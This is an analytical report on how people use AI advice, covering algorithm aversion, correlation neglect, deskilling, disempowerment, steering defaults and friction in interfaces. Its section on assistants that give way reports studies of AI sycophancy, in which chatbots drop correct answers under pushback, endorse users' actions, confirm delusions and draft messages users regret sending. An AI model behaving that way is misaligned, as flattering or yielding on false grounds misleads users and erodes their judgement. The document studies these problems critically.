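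Clear reliability information changes this. If test results convinced her that the adviser was 90% accurate on moles like this one, a disagreement would lower her confidence in her own answer from 90% to 50%, instead of lowering her opinion of the adviser, and she would have good reason to order a biopsy. Partial information also helps. If she began 95% sure that the adviser was the good one, agreement would raise that to 97% and disagreement would lower it to 87%, a gap of about 10 points instead of 36.

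This assumes that the doctor's 90% is accurate. If she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 90% sure, agreement should raise the chance that the adviser is good to 54%, and disagreement should lower it to 46%. Her overconfidence would lead her to dismiss a good adviser. An interface that shows the adviser's record but not the user's own record on similar cases therefore solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't help users check their own confidence.

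### Telling the causes of resistance apart

A log of overrides looks the same whether the user is biased, rightly confident or averse to algorithms, but each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | What testers would find | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Users reject contrary advice more often than their own record and the adviser's justify, whoever gives it | Evidence that users can weigh before they take sides |
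| Justified confidence | The answers that users refuse to give up are mostly right | Nothing, since the users are doing well |
| Algorithm aversion | Users reject the same advice more often under an AI's name than under a colleague's | A record of the AI's errors next to people's errors on the same cases |

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Correct advice that contradicts a user's firm belief may cause the same reaction, because it looks like an error to the user.

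People don't avoid algorithms for every task, though. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, in which the AI's capability and the task's need for personal treatment together predicted whether people chose an AI or a human. People often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate, yet readily use AI for stock forecasts. Designers should therefore test whether users are averse to AI in the actual task before trying to reduce that aversion.

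The Dutch experiments varied who gave the advice, so they can rule out algorithm aversion as the cause of the selective adherence they found. Cohen and colleagues always named an AI as the source, and the switching rates can't show whether their students resisted the advice because they disliked machines, were stubborn or were right.

### Cadets and the general public

Over-reliance and aversion can also vary separately. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person judged from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

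| AI advice on the easier images | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. That is probably true, but the second row is weak evidence for it. The paper describes the row as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the row's total for the cadets is 516, which is close to the total number of easier trials they did with AI advice (about 524, based on the study's design). If the row also includes trials where the AI agreed, a cadet who had the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting right advice. Much of the 44% could then be people whose first answer was already right.

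The first row is more reliable. Among trials with wrong advice only, a model that adjusts for differences between participants estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also had more reason to trust their own judgment, since they identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give. The difference in rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the comparison can't show that military training caused it.

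Cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding the description could not improve anyone's answers. The results suggest that a statement about testing influences only users who understand the value of testing.

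### When agreement adds no evidence

People who discount contrary advice may also give too much weight to advice that agrees with them. As with the scan summaries, agreement is strong evidence only if the two judgements are independent. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time and work from separate evidence, an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If the AI looked at the same border and colour as the doctor and drew the same inference, the chance that they are right is still 80%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and radiologists did this in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an MIT paper from February 2026, models a person who makes the same mistake.

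In November, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when the mistake does harm. In their model, a user with a yes-or-no question adds up the evidence:

score = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Evidence for "yes" is positive, evidence for "no" is negative, and the user answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Trust is 1 if she applies no discount to the AI. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. A rational user would give the AI less weight as overlap rises, but a user with complete correlation neglect always gives it the same weight. An AI can then leave her less accurate than she would be alone if:

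overlap > 1 − (trust ÷ 2)

If a user fully trusts the AI, double counting can harm her decisions once she already knows more than half of the AI's evidence. If she half trusts it, the threshold rises to three-quarters, so some distrust protects a user who can't tell which evidence is new. The harm also occurs only if the AI is weak enough that its few new facts don't make up for the double counting.

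The loss of accuracy is small in this model. If a user who is right 80% of the time fully trusts an AI that is right 70% of the time, and their overlap is 90%, her accuracy would fall to about 79%. No other AI with the same overlap would lower it much further. The false confidence matters more, because a doctor who thinks she is 94% sure may skip a test that she would order if she were 80% sure.

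Kong and colleagues analysed 315 online workers who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, saw a response from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers' main mistake was to give the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational user would. Overlap was low, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data rule out complete correlation neglect. These results do not fit the comparison to an echo chamber that Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, makes in Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026).

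When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The simulation didn't change anyone's trust, though Infobae presents the gain as a result of adjusting it. The rule also drew on up to 50 earlier attempts by the AI at each question, which users don't see. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The researchers think the workers did better because they could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

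Correlation neglect is therefore a risk when people and AI read the same evidence, such as an X-ray. But these workers needed more help accepting advice that contradicted their beliefs than doubting advice that matched them.

### Presenting a disagreement

Designers can show the AI's evidence before its answer. If a doctor thinks a mole is harmless and first learns that the AI calls it a melanoma, she has already lowered her opinion of the AI by the time she reads its reasons. If she first sees that the mole has grown by two millimetres since March, she can weigh that fact before she knows the AI disagrees with her. Cohen and colleagues tested the usual order, with the explanation last. After students read the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (49.8% before, 48.8% after). No group saw the reasons first, so it is still a guess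 that this order works better, though it would be easy to test.

Another remedy is to name the point of disagreement. "You recorded the border as regular, but the system measured it as uneven" gives the doctor one thing to look at, whereas "melanoma, 85%" shows only that the system disagrees with her. Naming the point also reduces double counting, because it separates the evidence she lacked from the evidence she already had. For chatbots, Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* recommends separating what the user typed from what the system added, so that one argument doesn't look like several.

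No experiment here tests that design directly. In the closest one, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students law-school logic questions, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six questions out of ten.

| Students saw | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
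| Answer and LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The LLM's written reasoning helped students accept right advice and catch wrong advice, which explanations rarely do. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the same kind of questions. A student can compare an argument with her own step by step and see where they differ, and ChatGPT-5 may have made those steps easier to follow. But each group had only 20 students, and because they did not answer before seeing the advice, the study couldn't measure how many gave up a firm belief. On the visual puzzles, the LLM's explanations gave no significant benefit.

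Interfaces could also let users adjust the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and the size of the permitted change mattered little. For example, a teacher who expects a student to score 40 might reject an algorithm's forecast of 60, but accept 55 if she can move the forecast by up to five points. The limit also restricts how much error she can add if the algorithm was right. Without it, she could change the forecast to 40 and ignore the advice.

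A doctor can't adjust a diagnosis by five points, but she could correct the AI's description of a lesion's border and see whether its answer changes. The system should keep both the original and corrected versions. Otherwise a user can change the inputs until the output matches her belief, and the record won't show that the AI first disagreed with her.

A chatbot can also argue against a user's mistaken belief. MIT IDE's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026) describes work by Eric So in which a purpose-built chatbot produced lasting changes in people's financial misconceptions, which standard advice rarely shifts. This is encouraging when the designers know which belief is false, but in most decisions they don't, and a chatbot that is good at changing minds will also talk people out of right answers.

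### Assistants that give way

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. This includes dropping a right answer when users object.

Disagreement with an adviser helps the doctor identify the moles she most needs to look at again. If she and the adviser are each right 90% of the time and judge separately, they agree on 82% of moles and are right about 99% of those. On the 18% where they disagree, she is right only half the time. If the adviser gives way whenever she objects, every conversation ends in agreement, and she may feel as sure about those moles as about the rest.

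Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, measured how often chatbots changed their answers to maths and medical questions when challenged. Three leading models gave way in 58.2% of cases, moving from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The researchers got the improvements by pushing the models towards answers they knew to be correct, whereas a user with a false belief would push towards a wrong answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may give way more or less often.

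Users tend to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026). Participants who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that tunes its product on such ratings will make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, saying it had relied too much on short-term user feedback.

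Frantzi and colleagues found no association between flattery and changes of opinion in the spoken conversations they studied, so their results don't support flattering users to make contrary advice easier to accept.

An assistant that never gives way would be just as bad, since users often know something it doesn't. After an objection, the interface could keep the first answer on screen and give a reason for any change, such as "You told me that the patient takes warfarin" rather than just "You disagreed". Testers can check when the assistant gives way by objecting to right answers without a reason and to wrong answers with a good one. They should report the results of the two tests separately, because a model that always gives way would score perfectly on the second.

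## Keeping users able to decide for themselves

An assistant that gives a reason for changing its answer helps users see where its advice came from. User agency includes seeing what the system contributed, forming one's own judgement and being able to refuse the advice. Testers can check for all three with four questions about what users do.

- Can users say what the AI contributed? After a decision, testers ask a radiologist which findings she noticed herself and which the AI pointed out, then compare her answers with the log. Her memory alone isn't enough, since Mosier's pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared.
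- Do they still look for other evidence? Testers switch the AI off for a random half of the cases and count how often she opens the patient's earlier scans in each half. Looking less does little harm when the advice is right, so the cases with planted errors matter most.
- How much more work is it to refuse than to accept? Testers count the clicks, seconds and written words for each, and ask what happens afterwards. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe physicians who risk an "overprescriber" label, and potentially their licence, if they depart from the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. A count of clicks would miss that cost.
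- How well do they decide without the AI? Testers measure unaided accuracy before the AI arrives and again after months of use.

A user can do well on all four and still accept every suggestion, because agency requires the ability to disagree but doesn't require using it.

### Skills after the AI is gone

The best-known evidence on the last question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to flag possible growths. The study covered only procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage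 points.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study's design can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no comparison group that continued without AI, so a change in the season or mix of patients could have produced the same result. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but concentrated less when they had no prompts.

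If the loss is real, it also has to be weighed against the AI's benefit. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI raises that share by 14 points when doctors have it and lowers it by 6 points when they don't, they find adenomas in more patients overall once they use it in more than about 30% of procedures. This is only a rough guide, because the 14 and the 6 come from different hospitals. A doctor who moved to a hospital without AI would still find adenomas in fewer patients than if they had never used it.

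Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss, but in June Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) published a prospective trial covering doctors with different levels of experience, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In a prospective study, researchers can decide what to measure before it begins, whereas the Polish team had to work from past records, but this doesn't establish cause by itself. The most convincing design would randomly assign doctors to get the AI now or in a year, then test everyone without it at the same points, using recorded procedures with known adenomas. Testing them again some weeks after the AI is withdrawn would show whether any loss lasts.

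Short experiments can randomise people much more easily. The technology news site The Decoder reports one by Liu and colleagues in which people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI for the first 12 but not the last three. They solved nearly all of the first 12, but on the last three they got fewer right than people who had never had the AI, and skipped almost twice as many. Since chance decided who had the AI, the AI probably caused the difference. However, the other group had just practised on 12 problems alone, so the AI users may have missed some practice rather than lost skill they already had. They also faced the last three problems only minutes after using the AI, and pay didn't depend on the answers, so people had little reason to persist.

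The form of the help may matter more than whether people have help at all. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. In a later article on this line of research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the guidance later became wrong, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors.

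The article gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large these effects were. Its two claims also need different evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who gets direct answers but not who comes to rely on them. People who rely on them more may have been less attentive from the start.

The MIT Media Lab reports that, in a study of fake news, people who had used an AI to help them spot false stories were 15% worse at it without the AI than they had been before, although roughly a quarter felt they had improved. Testing users' skills is therefore more reliable than asking whether they have kept them. MIT News also reports that people tended to do better alone later when the AI asked guiding questions, even if the questions slowed them down at first.

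### Disempowerment in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people also ask chatbots about their marriages, their health and what kind of person they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

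- Distorted beliefs: in a severe case, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Distorted value judgements: the user hands moral questions to the AI and says she trusts only its ethical guidance.
- Distorted actions: the user lets the AI make many decisions across different parts of her life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against her values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, then regretted it and told the AI "it wasn't me".

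These are low rates, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. They are also less certain than they look. The model that rated severity came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe would still count as close. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate. However, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't track how a user becomes dependent over months.

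Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. They gave lower ratings to conversations with signs that the user regretted an action. As with flattery, tuning a chatbot on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scored answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

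In the feedback data, the share of conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise can't be attributed to any one version of Claude, because the kinds of people who leave feedback and what they are willing to disclose may also have changed.

### Steering without deceiving

Suppose a clinic's prescribing screen opens with the AI's choice of drug filled in, puts two cheaper drugs under "More options", and requires a written reason before a doctor can pick either. All three features push the doctor toward the AI's choice, even if every word on the screen is true. The AI's drug stays selected if she does nothing, she may never consider the cheaper ones, and choosing one of them takes time she may not have.

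Testers can measure how much each of these design choices affects doctors. To test the default, they can randomly vary which drug the screen fills in for similar patients. If 80% of doctors prescribe drug A when it is the default and 45% do when drug B is, the default determined the choice for about 35% of them. To test the effect of hiding drugs, they can ask doctors afterwards to list the options they had, since a doctor who can't name drug B did not reject it. To test whether having to write a reason discourages refusals, they can remove that requirement for half the doctors and see how many more refuse, and whether those refusals are right.

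A default is easiest to defend when it matches what most doctors choose when the field starts empty and takes one click to change. Steering is harder to defend when it depends on the user not noticing it. A clinic can steer openly by labeling the default and saying why it chose it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on earlier work that defines manipulation as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, a clinic that puts the cheaper drugs in a menu because tired doctors seldom open it is manipulating them, even if it never lies to them.

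Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a higher threshold for prohibition. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

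A default that steers people into a slightly more expensive phone contract may be manipulative but would probably do too little harm to fall under Article 5, though consumer law might still apply. A chatbot that gives debt advice and hides a free repayment plan from people who can't pay their rent comes much closer to falling under Article 5, because it exploits their economic situation and the harm could be serious. An experiment that varies the default would be useful evidence in such a case, since it shows how many people would have decided differently under another default.

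### Whether deferring gives up autonomy

Users can also stop judging for themselves without being manipulated. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of following wrong advice. In "weak" automation bias, people don't look at the available evidence against the advice, which the paper treats mainly as negligence. In "strong" automation bias, they have seen that evidence and follow the advice anyway. The paper argues that the strong form impairs their autonomy.

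The paper's main example is a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with spiky edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. She thinks the nodule is probably not benign, but the system classifies it as benign and she discharges the patient. If she was confident in her judgement, she acted against her own belief. If she was unsure, trusting the system may have been reasonable, but only if she would trust it less after it repeatedly turned out to be wrong, because autonomy includes being able to revise one's beliefs. The paper's third argument concerns her workplace. If she has to justify every departure from the system and gets less practice at judging alone, she may stop seeing herself as entitled to decide.

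One reply is that deferring to a better judge can itself be an exercise of autonomy. The radiologist wants a correct diagnosis, whoever makes it. If she has good evidence that the system is usually right when they disagree, following it reflects her own judgement about what to trust. She can think that the nodule looks suspicious and still conclude, given the system's advice, that it is probably benign. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they can't check. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is not disempowering in itself.

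The disagreement then depends on whether she has that evidence for cases like this one. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. He still follows it on a gig worker's application because it is generally accurate. The reply fails here because the system's general accuracy doesn't resolve his specific reason for doubt. Trusting the system also isn't enough to decide what to do. If the radiologist thinks the nodule is 80% likely to be benign after seeing the system's answer, the 20% chance of cancer is still a good reason for more tests.

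People sometimes set aside their own judgement with little reason. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. An expert's advice had no significant effect. The label made so much difference that it is hard to believe participants had carefully considered whose judgement was better.

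Two hypothetical pharmacists show where each argument applies. Both approve every verdict an AI gives on whether two drugs are safe together. The first compared the AI's record with her own on 500 old prescriptions, then decided to delegate the routine checks and keep children's doses for herself. She reviews the error rate every month. The second pharmacist's software began filling in the AI's verdicts after an update, and he still believes he checks each prescription.

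The autonomy argument is weak against the pharmacist who chose to delegate, because her actions follow from her beliefs and she would stop trusting the AI if its errors increased. Her colleague never judged the AI to be better than himself, so the same defense doesn't apply to him, even if the AI is excellent. But he may not be negligent if the update made the change hard to notice. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count evidence as accessible when the design makes it unreasonably hard to reach, which would shift much of the blame to the designer.

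The tests of agency would tell them apart, even though their approval logs would look identical. Only she can say what the AI does. If testers planted more errors, she would see the error rate rise and start checking again.

The pharmacist's choice to rely on the AI can become outdated, though. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. A sailor with GPS, for example, can manage without navigating by the stars. But the loss matters more if the pharmacist needs her old skill to judge whether she should still trust the AI. The interface could show her recent unaided results beside the AI's once a year and ask whether she wants to keep relying on it.

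### People who never see the screen

Even if the pharmacist chose to delegate, her patients did not. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make serious decisions about others owe them reasons that bear on their case, and "the system is usually right" is not such a reason.

Ji similarly complains that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between someone who "opts", facing a life-changing choice and making it her own, and someone who "drifts" into a new life through inertia or procedure. The illusion of opting arises when a system keeps the appearance of choice but weakens the person's ability to understand, question and revise the path it lays out.

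Suppose a school's software scores a pupil as a poor fit for university, and her adviser shows her three apprenticeships. She picks one freely, but she never learns that her adviser left out other options because of the score. Improving the adviser's screen might lead to a better score or a more careful adviser, but the pupil still wouldn't know that anything had been left out.

Ji proposes that institutions keep records of the assumptions behind recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and give them a second chance when a recommended path fails. Ji argues that this matters most for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and contains no data. Ji accepts that parents and teachers also narrow what a young person thinks is possible, but offers no measure of when an AI's influence makes a choice illusory.

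Auditors could make the problem more concrete by adapting the four tests of agency. They could check whether the pupil knows that an AI played a part and which facts it used, whether she can add evidence of her own, and how many steps it takes to reach someone with the power to change the result. As in the audits of officials, a second adviser who hasn't seen the score could advise a sample of pupils, to show whether the score rules out options that a person would have left open.

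### What friction costs

Designers can protect users' agency through deliberate friction, which means adding steps, such as cognitive forcing, that slow users down. Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", which show users a reason to doubt the advice. A defeater might warn that the input data are unreliable, or show laboratory results that fit a different diagnosis. They report no test of defeaters, and they acknowledge that too many would overload users or become a formality. They also acknowledge that prompts for reflection don't suit decisions people must make in seconds.

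Friction costs time on every case, including the many where the advice is right. An extra 20 seconds on each of 60 cases takes 20 minutes out of a working day. Users may also abandon the tool, which can cancel the benefit:

share of users who can leave before the benefit is gone = accuracy gained from friction ÷ (accuracy with friction − accuracy without AI)

If friction raises accuracy from 85% to 88%, and users working alone are right 75% of the time, the benefit is gone once about 23% of users (3 ÷ 13) give up the tool and work alone. Experiments with paid participants are a poor guide to this dropout rate, because people who want their fee will put up with steps they would avoid at work. A product team could measure the rate by giving the extra steps to a random half of its users and counting how many in each half are still using the tool three months later.

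It makes sense to put friction where it protects the most agency for the least time. A user could answer a few questions when she first hands a task to the AI and again when the AI changes, instead of on every case. To keep up her skills, she could practise on old cases with known answers. An endoscopist, for example, could search recorded colonoscopies for adenomas without AI, so no patient would have to go without the AI's help.
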